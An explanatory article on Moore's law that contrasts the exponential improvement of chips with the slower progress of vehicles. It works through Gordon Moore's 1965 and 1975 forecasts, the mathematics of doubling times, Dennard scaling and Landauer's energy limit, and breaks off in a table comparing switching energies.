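# Moore's law and the contrast with transport: why computing improved exponentially and vehicles did not

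## What does the comparison between chips and vehicles claim?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, published the first version in 1965. He put the interval at one year, then lengthened it to two in 1975. Some form of the doubling continued for about half a century. Cars, trains and aircraft also improved a great deal during the twentieth century, but their speeds rose for some decades and then levelled off. Writers on technology often compare the two records, usually by asking what a car would be like today if it had improved as much as a chip.

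Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, compared chips with cars in May 2015, at a party in San Francisco for the fiftieth anniversary of Moore's article. Since Intel's first microprocessor (a chip that holds a computer's central processing unit) went on sale in 1971, the company's chips had improved their performance by a factor of 3,500 and their energy efficiency by a factor of 90,000, at one 60,000th of the cost, according to *Intel celebrates Moore’s Law… with Gordon Moore* (Lashinsky, 2015). Krzanich said that a 1971 Volkswagen Beetle that had improved as much would travel at 300,000 miles per hour, cover 2 million miles on a gallon of fuel and cost four cents. He added that the driver would still have got stuck on Highway 101 on the way to the party, according to the columnist Thomas Friedman in The Daily Astorian's *Moore’s law turns 50* (2015).

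The comparison scales a car's figures by Intel's improvement factors for chips. Reversing the calculation gives a starting car with a top speed of 86 miles per hour, fuel economy of 22 miles per gallon and a price of $2,400, all plausible for a Beetle of that year.

In March 2016, The Economist applied the growth in computing power since Intel's first microprocessor, which it put at a factor of 400,000, to cars and buildings. The fastest car of 1971, the Ferrari Daytona, reached 280 kilometres per hour. Multiplied by 400,000, that would be a tenth of the speed of light. The same multiplication would make New York's twin towers reach half way to the Moon. *The future of computing*, by Ortiz, quotes the article at length.

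Moore had used the comparison long before either of them. In *Nanometers and Gigabucks*, Moore (1996) told an audience that if the car industry had improved as much as the chip industry had over the previous 35 years, cars would travel at several million miles an hour and get a million miles to the gallon. He said that replacing a Rolls-Royce would cost less than parking it downtown for the evening. A listener pointed out that the car would also be about an inch tall and two inches long. The objection is sound because chips improved largely through engineers making their parts smaller, and a car has to stay big enough to hold people.

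Others have objected to making the comparison at all. Tech Design Forums' *Still using Moore's Law to beat up on the automotive industry?* (2016), written by an employee of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, complained that reporters habitually cast the car industry as the dull one. It called The Economist's pairing apples-to-oranges but did not explain the mismatch. Its main reply was that cheap computing was already transforming cars, citing Google's self-driving vehicles. This is a fair point about cars, but it does not address the difference in rates of improvement.

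### Three claims in one joke

Anyone who tells the joke claims that chips improved exponentially, that vehicles did not, and that the difference shows something about technology in general. Each claim needs its own evidence.

The claim about chips is the easiest to support. Transistor counts doubled about every two years for more than 50 years, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023).

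The claim that vehicles did not improve exponentially needs more careful wording, because "exponential" can mean very fast or, in its exact sense, growing by the same percentage each year. Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and technology, noted in *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, that the speed of intercontinental travel has barely changed since the Boeing 707 of 1958. Smil also calculated that the fuel efficiency of new American cars rose by an average of 2.5% a year between 1973 and 2014. Growth at a steady 2.5% a year is slow, but it is exponential in the exact sense. A more defensible claim is that some measures of vehicle performance stopped improving, while others improved far more slowly than chips did.

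Some people treat chips as the standard for technology in general and see other industries as laggards, while Smil saw chips as the exception. He argued that their success had raised false hopes for everything from hypersonic aircraft to cancer cures. In his figures for crops, power stations, lighting, steel and transport, most gains were 1.5 to 3% a year. Smil picked those cases himself, so they show that slow improvement is common in important industries, but not how common it is across all of them. Moore's view was close to Smil's. In the 1996 talk, he said he knew of no other technology with million-fold reductions in cost.

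AI forecasters care about the comparison because some treat AI as a continuation of the computing trend, while others expect it to level off as aircraft speeds did. An example of the first view is *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which likened the fall in the computation needed to train AI models to a given level of performance to Moore's law in its early years.

### Transistors and integrated circuits

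A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. A signal at one terminal determines whether current flows between the other two. In a digital computer, the on and off states stand for 1 and 0, and engineers combine switches into circuits that add, compare and store numbers. With more switches, a machine can do more of this work at once or hold more data.

In the late 1950s, manufacturers already made transistors in batches. Moore described how Fairchild Semiconductor, where he then worked, formed tens of identical transistors on a wafer, a thin silicon disc about three-quarters of an inch across. Workers then cut the wafer apart and attached wires to each piece. Anyone who wanted a circuit had to buy individual transistors and connect them.

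An integrated circuit, or chip, avoids most of that labour because its transistors stay together on one piece of silicon, connected by thin films of metal on the surface. Jack Kilby built an early integrated circuit at Texas Instruments, and Robert Noyce at Fairchild worked out how to make a practical one from the flat "planar" transistors the company was producing. Fairchild made its first planar integrated circuit in 1961. Thirty-five years later, by Moore's account, a chip with millions of transistors cost as much as a single transistor had in the late 1950s.

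### Linear growth, exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount each year, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a company with sales of $1,000 in its first year. In the twelfth year, its sales pass $2 million if they have doubled every year, but reach only $12,000 if they have grown by $1,000 a year. On an ordinary graph, the doubling curve looks almost flat for the first several years and then rises steeply, although the percentage growth rate never changes.

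The formula for exponential improvement is

q = q0·exp(k·t)

Here q is some measure of performance, such as speed or computation per dollar, q0 is its value at the start, and t is the time in years. The constant k is the improvement rate, and exp(k·t) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power k·t. The doubling time is the value of t at which q equals 2·q0. At that point exp(k·t) = 2, and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives t = 0.693/k. Because q0 cancels, the quantity takes as long to go from one million to two million as from one to two.

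The rate k is close to the yearly percentage increase when growth is slow, but noticeably lower when growth is fast. IEEE Spectrum, for instance, equates doubling every 18 months with an exponential growth rate of 46% a year. That figure is k, since 0.693/1.5 is about 0.462. The quantity itself rises by 59% a year, because exp(0.462) is about 1.59.

Differences in growth rate compound, so they produce much larger differences in outcome over a few decades. A quantity that doubles every two years has a k of 0.35 and rises 41% a year. In fifty years it doubles 25 times, growing by a factor of about 34 million. A quantity that grows by 3% a year needs more than 23 years to double, and in fifty years it grows by a factor of about 4.4. The first quantity's k is roughly twelve times the second's, but its growth factor after fifty years is more than seven million times as large.

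The same formula can be rearranged to give the doubling times implied by the car jokes. All the factors below measure change from Intel's 1971 microprocessor to 2015 or 2016.

| Version | Measure of chips | Improvement factor | Implied doubling time | Result for the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krzanich | Performance | 3,500 | 3.7 years | 300,000 miles per hour |
| Krzanich | Energy efficiency | 90,000 | 2.7 years | 2 million miles per gallon |
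| Krzanich | Cost (falling) | 60,000 | 2.8 years (halving) | Four cents |
| The Economist | Computing power | 400,000 | 2.4 years | A tenth of the speed of light |

None of these measures doubled every two years, since a measure that did would have grown about 4 million-fold over 44 years. Krzanich and The Economist also differ by a factor of more than 100 on what sounds like the same property, the power of a processor. A speaker for Intel told Marketplace (2017) that a car could drive from the Earth to the Sun on one gallon, a figure reached by applying the two-year doubling directly to fuel economy instead of using measurements. That distance is about 93 million miles, some 46 times Krzanich's figure from 2015. The jokes convey the scale of the gap between chips and cars, but to take a rate from them, a reader would need to know which property of the chip the teller had in mind.

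### Why a logarithmic plot shows a straight line

On an ordinary scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic scale they stand for equal multiples, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sit at even intervals. Taking the logarithm of the formula above gives

ln q = ln q0 + k·t

which is the equation of a straight line with slope k. Exponential improvement therefore appears as a straight line, and a faster rate as a steeper one. A line that bends towards the horizontal means that the percentage growth is falling, even if the absolute gains are still getting bigger. A plateau, a period of years in which performance barely improves, shows up as a flat stretch.

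The doubling time can be calculated from the slope. *Exponential growth*, a guide from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford, does this for cases in an epidemic. The logarithm of the case count rose in a straight line with a slope of 0.251 per day, so the doubling time was 0.693 divided by 0.251, or 2.76 days.

Logarithmic plots make huge changes look modest. Moore drew his 1965 graph on a scale where each step upward meant one doubling. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he conceded that this made it hard to see that his line ran from sixty components to sixty thousand.

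### S-curves

"No exponential like this goes on forever," Moore said at the 2015 anniversary, in the interview that The Daily Astorian printed. Growth that starts out nearly exponential, then slows and approaches a ceiling, traces an S-curve, also called a sigmoid. The simplest equation for one is

rate of growth of q = k·q·(1 − q/L)

where L is the ceiling. The term in brackets does all the work. While q is only 1% of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.99, and growth runs at 99% of the pure exponential rate. At 10% of the ceiling it still runs at 90%. Halfway up, the percentage growth has dropped to half its original value, and from there the yearly gains shrink as well, until the curve is almost flat.

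This makes it hard to estimate the ceiling from early data. Real measurements scatter by more than a percent or two, so an S-curve and a true exponential fit them equally well for a long time. A straight line on a logarithmic plot shows how fast the quantity has been growing, but predicting when the growth will slow requires other information, such as a physical limit or a rising cost.

Moore gave one of his own predictions as an example. In a 1975 talk he observed that silicon wafers had been growing about as fast as the chips cut from them, and said they could be expected to keep growing. A colleague at Intel later told him that the extrapolation implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. When Moore told the story, the industry was using wafers 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches, across. That was sixteen times the diameter of wafers in 1959, but much smaller than the extrapolation implied.

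When a technology nears its limit, a new one with a higher limit may replace it, so performance at the same task can keep improving after each technology's own S-curve has flattened. Forecasters call the curve traced by the whole succession an envelope curve. Computing moved this way from vacuum tubes to individual transistors and then to chips. Ocean travel moved from liners to propeller aircraft and then to jets, but no faster kind of aircraft has since replaced the subsonic jet.

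## What did Gordon Moore predict, and how accurate was he?

Moore published his prediction in the trade magazine Electronics in April 1965, when he was director of research and development at Fairchild. The editors had asked him what would happen to the components industry over the next ten years. At the time, an integrated circuit cost more than the same circuit built from separate parts, and the military was the main buyer. Moore wanted to convince other customers that chips would become the cheap way to make electronics. Moore recalled in Gibbs's interview *Gordon E. Moore* that he noticed the yearly doubling only while writing the article, and that his argument did not depend on the exact rate.

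Sceptics could point to the yield, the share of transistors on a wafer that worked, which was only 10 to 20% in 1965. If each transistor has a 20% chance of working, a circuit with eight of them will work about once in 390,000 attempts. Moore replied in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that ordinary integrated circuits already had yields comparable with those of individual devices. He saw no physical obstacle to a yield of 100% and thought that reaching it required only more engineering.

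### Why one size of chip is cheapest

Moore's argument was about cost per component, where a component is a transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor. A manufacturer pays about the same to process and package a small piece of silicon whether it holds five components or ten, so doubling the number of components in a simple circuit nearly halves the cost of each. But a single defect can ruin a chip, and a chip with more components has more places for a defect to fall. Beyond a certain number of components, the manufacturer throws away so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number.

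Moore drew this as a set of U-shaped curves and gave no formula, but a simple model has the same shape:

cost per component = C / (n·Y)

The cost per component is C/(nY), where C is the cost of making one chip, n is the number of components on it, and Y is the yield. If defects fall at random, with one for every m components on average, then Y = exp(−n/m), and the cost per component is lowest when n equals m. If m is 50, each component on a 10-component chip costs 2.2 times as much as one on a 50-component chip. The ratio is 5 for a 200-component chip and about 800 for a 500-component chip. If engineers halve the number of defects per component, m doubles. The chip with the lowest cost per component then has twice as many components, and each costs half as much.

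In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) estimated that in 1962 the cost per component was lowest on chips with about ten components. By 1965 that number had risen to about 50. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make as in 1965. On those figures, a whole chip would cost twice as much but hold 20 times as many components. For 1975 he forecast 65,000 components, which he calculated would take up about a quarter of a square inch at the dimensions manufacturers were already using. Wafers were usually an inch or more across.

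The 1965 prediction was therefore about the chip with the cheapest components, not the speed of computers or the largest chip anyone could build. Moore did expect the largest chips on sale to stay close to the size at which components were cheapest, because costs climb steeply beyond it, and he later tracked his forecast using the most complex chips available. Other people then dropped the condition about cost and, according to Microprocessor Report (2004), reduced Moore's careful wording to a statement that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 12 months.

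### Five chips from one company

Moore drew his line through five points, each representing a Fairchild product. David Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum, identified the products half a century later from a torn memo that one of Moore's colleagues had kept. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* gives their component counts as 1 in 1959 (a single transistor), 7 in 1962, about 18 in 1963, 34 in 1964 and 58 in 1965. Fairchild had not yet released the 1965 product when Moore plotted it.

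The count rose from 1 to 58 in six years, doubling every 1.02 years on average, so annual doubling fits very well. But from 1962 onwards it grew by factors of 2.6, 1.9 and 1.7 in successive years, and someone else could have forecast a slowdown from the same chips.

The numbers in the article are not quite consistent either. Microprocessor Report pointed out that 50 components in 1965, doubling every year, would become 1,600 in 1970 and 51,200 in 1975, but Moore gave 1,000 and 65,000. His 1975 figure makes sense if the count starts from a single transistor in 1959, since sixteen doublings give 65,536. He took the 1970 figure from his cost curves.

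Moore's forecast for 1975 was remarkably accurate for an extrapolation from five data points. The most complex chip he could find for that year was a memory with about 32,000 components, half the number he had forecast. Starting from about 60 components in 1965, the industry had achieved nine doublings in ten years rather than the ten he predicted, as Moore said at an anniversary event transcribed in Microprocessor Report (2005).

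In a critical history of the law, Mollick (2006) argued that the steady growth in Moore's 1975 graph was partly a result of which chips Moore chose to plot. The graph has no chips for the years between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the potential limit. According to Mollick, the chips on sale in those years would have fallen below the line.

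EEJournal's list contains some evidence against this. It includes two later Fairchild chips, one from 1966 with 125 components and one from 1967 with about 264, close to the 128 and 256 on Moore's line for those years. Moore's colleague picked these chips for slides meant to illustrate the trend, so they show only that at least one company could keep up with the line. Mollick may still be right about most chips on the market.

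### Why the doubling time went from one year to two

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, examined where the growth had come from. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area since 1959, because manufacturers had reduced the density of defects and could make bigger chips without losing too many. Lines and the spaces between them had also become finer, from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Moore estimated that this let engineers pack about 32 times as many components into the same area.

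Together, larger chips and finer lines accounted for a 640-fold increase. Yearly doubling since 1959 implied an increase of about 65,000-fold, which left a factor of about 100 to explain. Moore attributed this remaining factor to "circuit and device cleverness". Designers wasted less of the chip on wiring and on isolating components from each other, and they had shrunk the components towards the smallest size the process allowed.

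The three factors multiply, so it is easier to compare them as numbers of doublings, which add up:

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 |
| Circuit and device cleverness | About 100 | 6.7 |
| All three | About 65,000 | 16 |

Cleverness had contributed more than either of the other two factors, but Moore thought it was nearly exhausted. He based this on the 1975 memory chip, a charge-coupled device (CCD), which holds data as small packets of electric charge and passes them from one location to the next. A CCD's working parts sit side by side with no contacts between them, so designers had almost no empty space left to remove. Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four.

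Without cleverness, growth would depend on larger chips and finer lines, which had accounted for 9.3 of the 16 doublings, or 58%. Moore did not think his data justified such precision, so he rounded the share to half. Half as many doublings in the same time means one every two years instead of every year.

Moore's prediction would have been more accurate if he had used the unrounded figures. If 9.3 doublings take 16 years, each takes about 1.7 years, or 21 months. At the anniversary event in 2005, Moore said that the actual pace since 1975 had been close to one doubling every 21 months.

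### Knowing too much

Moore's analysis implied that the slowdown should begin at once, but he forecast that it would begin in about five years. He knew that Intel had a CCD memory with four times the capacity almost ready to announce, and was working on another with four times the capacity of that one. He expected these products to keep the industry on the old curve for a while.

Intel never brought its CCD memory chips to market. The materials used to package chips gave off alpha particles, a form of radiation, and a single particle could erase several bits of data in a CCD. Ordinary memory chips had the same problem to a lesser degree, and Intel's engineers used the CCDs to study it. The same sensitivity makes CCDs good image sensors for cameras.

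With the CCD memories gone, the doubling time lengthened immediately. Five more years of yearly doubling would have multiplied the component count by 32, while doubling every two years multiplied it by 5.7. Taken literally, Moore's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of almost six from 1980 onwards, and he wrote in 2006 that he "knew too much". He had the later growth rate about right.

Moore had a general argument that gave the right answer, but he set it aside because of particular products he could see in the laboratory. Inside knowledge had helped him in 1965, though, when the last of his five data points was an unreleased chip. Mollick thought such knowledge also made the 1975 forecast less impressive than it looks, because anyone working at Intel could have seen that designers were running out of space to save on the chip.

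### The 57-inch wafer

The extrapolation of wafer sizes to 57 inches by 2000 comes from the same talk, though the figure does not appear in the printed version. Moore later gave slightly different accounts of it. At a conference in 2003, he said he had made the projection "a bit tongue in cheek" and had remembered it as 56 inches until a colleague checked. Four years later, he told an audience that he had made a slide of it to show how ridiculous such extrapolation was (Fortt, 2007, in *Live*).

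Whoever calculated the wafer-size forecast must have assumed unusually fast growth. Wafers grew from three-quarters of an inch in 1959 to three inches in 1975, and continuing at that exponential rate would give about 26 inches in 2000. Even that is more than twice the size the industry reached.

Moore used the same method for wafers as he had for components in 1965, plotting a few points on logarithmic paper and extending the line. His 1975 forecast for components was more trustworthy because he had split the growth into its causes and asked whether each could continue.

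### Where the 18 months came from

Many people know Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months. Moore repeatedly denied saying this and credited the figure to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. At the 2005 event, House said that a doubling of transistors every two years was a nice fact but not much use for selling microprocessors. Since the extra transistors let performance double about every 18 months, Intel's marketing used that number instead. Customers then confused the two and said that transistors doubled every 18 months.

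Microprocessor Report had offered another explanation in 2004, that people had split the difference between 12 and 24 months. House's account is more convincing, because he was describing his own work and Moore, who was in the room, agreed. House's number was also roughly right for performance, since Moore's figures for Intel processors from 1971 to 2003 show a doubling about every 20 months.

The name "Moore's law" came from Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology who had known Moore since about 1959. Moore's article never uses the word "law". Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* dates Mead's first use of the name to the early 1970s, while Mollick's account puts it in about 1975 or 1976. According to Mollick, Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, was the first to use the name in a general publication, in 1977. Noyce wrote about chips for Science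 and Scientific American that year and reproduced Moore's graph, but he did not explain how Moore had chosen the chips. Mollick believes these articles did much to give the law its reputation for accuracy.

### Testing the two-year rule

Microprocessor Report started from 50 transistors in 1965 and calculated how many a chip would have in 2004 under each version of Moore's law. Doubling every 12 months would give 27.4 trillion, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 24 months 37 million. Intel's 2004 processors had between 125 million and 592 million.

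The magazine judged the 24-month version "just about right", although actual chips had 3 to 16 times as many transistors as it implied. The comparison was unfair to Moore, because he proposed the two-year interval only in 1975 and did not mean it to apply to the decade before. Doubling every two years from the 32,000 components of 1975 gives about 760 million for 2004. Intel's largest processor, with 592 million, was not far short of that.

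Mollick plotted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months. Chips also grew over this period, so the number of transistors per chip doubled faster.

A longer test starts with Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, which had about 2,300 transistors. In January 2026 the chip company Nvidia announced Rubin, a processor for AI computing with 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). The doubling time follows from the number of doublings between the two:

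log2(336,000,000,000 / 2,300) = 27.1 doublings

55 years / 27.1 = 2.03 years per doubling

If transistor counts had doubled exactly every two years since the 4004, a chip in 2026 would have 437 billion transistors, about 30% more than Rubin has. Doubling every 18 months would have given 250 trillion.

Rubin is a graphics processor, designed to do many simple calculations at once, while the 4004 was a central processor. Nvidia's new central processor, Vera, is a closer match, and Wccftech puts it at 227 billion transistors. The comparison also depends on what counts as one chip. Rubin consists of two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Apple likewise built its M3 Ultra of 2025 by linking two dies. Moore's original argument concerned components on a single piece of silicon, and by that standard Rubin's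 count should be halved. The table also includes the MI455X, an AI processor that has 320 billion transistors according to AMD (2026).

| Chip | Year | Transistors | Doublings since the 4004 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M3 Ultra (two dies) | 2025 | 184 billion | 26.3 | 2.06 years |
| Nvidia Vera | 2026 | 227 billion | 26.6 | 2.07 years |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 320 billion | 27.1 | 2.03 years |
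| Nvidia Rubin (two dies) | 2026 | 336 billion | 27.1 | 2.03 years |
| One Rubin die | 2026 | 168 billion | 26.1 | 2.11 years |

The choice of chip hardly matters. Over 55 years, halving the final transistor count removes one of 27 doublings and lengthens the doubling time by about a month. The test is also poor at detecting a recent change of pace, because several slow years at the end would barely alter the average.

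Moore's 1965 claim was about cost, which these counts don't measure. Rubin has more transistors than almost any other processor, but they are not necessarily the cheapest. A better test is the average price of a transistor, which Moore calculated by dividing the industry's yearly revenue by the number of transistors it shipped. In his 2003 talk, he said this price had fallen over 35 years from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar. That is a five-million-fold reduction, equivalent to the price halving every 19 months.

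## Why did making transistors smaller improve them in every respect?

Doubling the number of transistors on a chip would have been little use if the smaller ones had worked badly, or if the extra ones had overheated the chip. In the early 1970s a group at IBM led by Robert Dennard found a way to shrink transistors that avoided both problems and also made them faster.

Critchlow (1999) recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* that IBM wanted a new kind of memory to fill the gap between magnetic disks, which were slow, and main memory, which was expensive. The target was a thousandth of a cent per bit (a single 1 or 0), about 1,000 times cheaper than main memory at the time. Reaching it meant, among other things, shortening transistors from about 5 micrometres to 1.

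IBM was working with a type of transistor called a MOSFET, now the standard type in digital chips. Two of its terminals, the source and the drain, lie in the surface of the silicon with a short gap between them. The third, the gate, sits above the gap on a thin layer of insulator. A voltage on the gate draws electrons into the gap, so current can flow across it. Zones with almost no mobile charge surround the source and the drain. If designers made the gap shorter than about 4 micrometres and changed nothing else, these zones began to merge and the gate lost control of the current, as Dennard (1981) later explained.

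Lowering the voltage makes the zones narrower, and so does adding more of the impurity atoms that manufacturers use to control how silicon conducts. Dennard's group realised they could use both to shrink the zones in proportion to everything else.

### The scaling rules

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) divided every dimension of the transistor, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor s. They also divided the voltages by s and multiplied the concentration of impurity atoms by s. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, therefore stays the same, so electrons travel through the smaller transistor at the same speed and the insulator is under no greater stress.

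The other changes follow from these:

| Property | Depends on | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | Length × width | 1/s² |
| Transistors per unit area | 1 / area | s² |
| Capacitance of the gate | Area / insulator thickness | 1/s |
| Current | Width (at a constant field) | 1/s |
| Switching delay | Capacitance × voltage / current | 1/s |
| Power per transistor | Voltage × current | 1/s² |
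| Energy per switching operation | Power × delay | 1/s³ |
| Power per unit area | Power per transistor / area | Unchanged |

A gate's capacitance is the charge it holds per volt. A transistor switches by moving this charge on or off the gate, so the delay is the charge divided by the current. The charge falls by a factor of s² and the current only by a factor of s, so the transistor switches s times faster.

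The last row of the table mattered most for building large chips. Each transistor uses 1/s² as much power, and s² times as many fit into the same area, so a chip of the same size gives off no more heat than before. The group wrote that even with many more circuits on a chip, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

They tested the rules with s = 5, comparing transistors that had insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick. When they plotted the smaller transistor's voltage and current on scales reduced fivefold, its curves were very similar to the larger one's. They attributed the exact match in current partly to luck, because more accurate measurements showed that electrons moved about 10% less easily in the smaller device. Dennard had presented the work at a 1972 conference, where, by his own account, the audience laughed at the 20-nanometre insulator. Many engineers thought 100 nanometres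 was close to the practical limit.

Others had worked on scaling before. Computer History Museum's *1974* lists a 1962 report by Thomas Stanley on scaling principles for this family of transistors. The IBM group added a working 1-micrometre transistor for digital circuits and a simple set of rules that engineers could apply repeatedly.

### Five generations of shrinking

Chip makers usually reduced dimensions by about 30% at a time, which corresponds to s = 1.4. Since 1.4² is almost 2, about twice as many transistors fit into the same area. Each one was about 40% faster and used half the power, so total power stayed the same. *The Future of Microprocessors* works through the same example and calls the result "almost too good to be true".

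The gains compound when manufacturers repeat the step. The table uses the square root of 2, about 1.414, for s and compares each later chip with a starting chip of the same area.

| Generations | Transistors | Speed of each | Power of each | Total power | Switching operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8 | 1/8 | 1 | 23 |
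| 4 | 16 | 4 | 1/16 | 1 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.7 | 1/32 | 1 | 181 |

After five generations, the chip can perform 181 times as many switching operations per second on the same power. IBM's single-step reduction from 5 micrometres to 1 was equivalent to slightly less than five generations.

A computer program does not run 181 times as fast, however, because a processor cannot use all its extra transistors equally well. According to a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule, a processor's performance rises with the square root of its number of transistors. Doubling the transistors therefore raises performance by about 40%, and the faster switching raises it by another 40%, so performance roughly doubles with each generation. Over five generations, it increases by a factor of about 32.

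The industry followed Dennard's rules only loosely. From the mid-1970s to about 1990, manufacturers kept shrinking transistors but held the supply voltage at 5 volts so that new chips would work with existing ones. At constant voltage, power per unit area rises in theory by a factor of s³, or 2.8 times per generation. It rose more slowly in real chips, partly because manufacturers switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws almost no current except while switching. By about 1990, as Critchlow describes, heat and reliability concerns were forcing voltages down.

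Even then, designers used some of the benefit to raise speed more than the scaling rules allowed. Fred Pollack of Intel noted that clock frequency was doubling with each generation instead of rising by half. He expected voltage to fall by only 20% per generation, and power per unit area to rise by 30 to 80%.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, the growing number of transistors would eventually have melted the chip. Manufacturers did have to keep reducing the power each transistor used. But transistor counts kept doubling through about fifteen years of constant voltage, so manufacturers did not always have to follow Dennard's scaling rules.

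Smaller transistors account for only part of the increase in processor speed. Critchlow estimated that transistors became about 100 times faster between 1975 and 2000, while clock frequencies rose about 3,000-fold over a similar period. Faster transistors therefore account for about 6.6 of the 11.6 doublings in clock frequency. He attributed the rest to better circuits, better processor designs and putting more functions on one chip.

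### Why there were so few trade-offs

Moore said in his 1995 talk, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, that "by making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously," and called this an exception to Murphy's law. Chips became faster and cheaper and used less power, and systems became more reliable as more of their parts moved onto a single chip. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack also described the lack of trade-offs as very unusual in engineering.

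Engineers usually face trade-offs because improving one property uses up something that another property needs. A thicker beam carries a greater load, but it is heavier and costs more. Transistors of a fixed size have trade-offs too, since a higher voltage makes them switch faster but increases the energy per operation with the square of the voltage. Shrinking a transistor reduces the silicon it occupies, the charge it moves and the distance the electrons travel. All three reductions are improvements, and the customer loses nothing from them because a transistor only has to switch a current on and off.

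Two properties did not improve, as Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974. One was the delay in the wires. Shrinking a wire by a factor of s divides its length by s and its cross-section by s², so its resistance rises by a factor of s. Its capacitance falls by the same factor, so a signal takes as long to travel along it as before, even though the transistors are faster. Manufacturers later eased the problem by adding layers of thicker wiring and switching to copper.

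The other was leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor when it is off. Making a transistor smaller does not make it switch off more sharply, so lowering the voltage at which it turns on lets much more current leak through. The group accepted this extra leakage as a consequence of working at room temperature. Three decades later, leakage was the main reason Dennard scaling broke down.

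### How little a bit needs

A transistor can shrink so far and still do its job because it handles information. Anything with two distinguishable states can represent a bit, whatever its size or weight.

In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, a lecture at the California Institute of Technology in December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman considered how few atoms could store a bit of information (Feynman, 1960). He allowed each bit a cube of 5 × 5 × 5 atoms, enough to keep it from being lost as atoms drifted. He estimated that all the books in the world, some 24 million volumes, contained about 10¹⁵ bits. At about 100 atoms per bit, they would fit into a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide, about the size of the smallest speck of dust the eye can see. He noted that DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit.

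Computers in 1959 filled rooms. Feynman thought that one able to recognise a face might have to be as big as the Pentagon, and that it would be slow because its signals could not travel faster than light. Faster computers would therefore have to be smaller. He knew of no physical law against making their parts far smaller, and suggested wires 10 or 100 atoms across.

Feynman also considered shrinking a car. He calculated that with parts accurate to about ten atoms, it could be 4,000 times smaller, or about a millimetre across. Petrol would not explode in such a small engine because the heat would escape too quickly, so the car would need another source of power. Even with one, he saw no practical use for a car that small.

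The lecture anticipated the shrinking of chips but probably did little to cause it. It became famous only in the 1990s, according to Eigler in *Feynman's Vision*, after the industry had been making transistors smaller for three decades.

There is also a lower limit on energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit must release at least this much heat:

minimum heat = k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin (not the improvement rate), and T is the absolute temperature. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. The memory now has fewer possible states, so by the second law of thermodynamics it must give off heat to compensate. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

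Experiments support Landauer's limit. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule nanomagnetic switch supports fundamental limit of computing*, a team that included Jeffrey Bokor erased bits stored in tiny magnets and measured about twice the minimum energy, which was consistent with the limit given the uncertainty. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026) reports that the energy needed to manipulate another experimental memory is of the same order of magnitude as the limit.

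The transistors of the early 1970s used vastly more. The larger transistor in the IBM group's comparison was 5 micrometres long and had 100 nanometres of silicon dioxide under its gate. It ran at up to about 15 volts. If its gate was square, the capacitance and the energy stored on it were

C = 3.9 × 8.85 × 10⁻¹² × (5 × 10⁻⁶)² / 10⁻⁷ = 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ farads

½·C·V² = ½ × 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 15² = about 10⁻¹² joules

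That is about 340 million times Landauer's limit.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a range of 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules for switching a logic gate, a small circuit of a few transistors, in modern processors. The lecture slides *Energy efficiency* give about 100,000 kT for the simplest logic gate on late-1990s chips with 0.25-micrometre features. *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing* (Frank and Lewis, 2022) cites the industry roadmap's figure for 2037, which is about 80 kT for a single conducting channel in a transistor.

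| Device | Energy per switching operation (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5-micrometre transistor, early 1970s | 10⁻¹² | 340 million |
| Simplest logic gate, late 1990s | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 140,000 |
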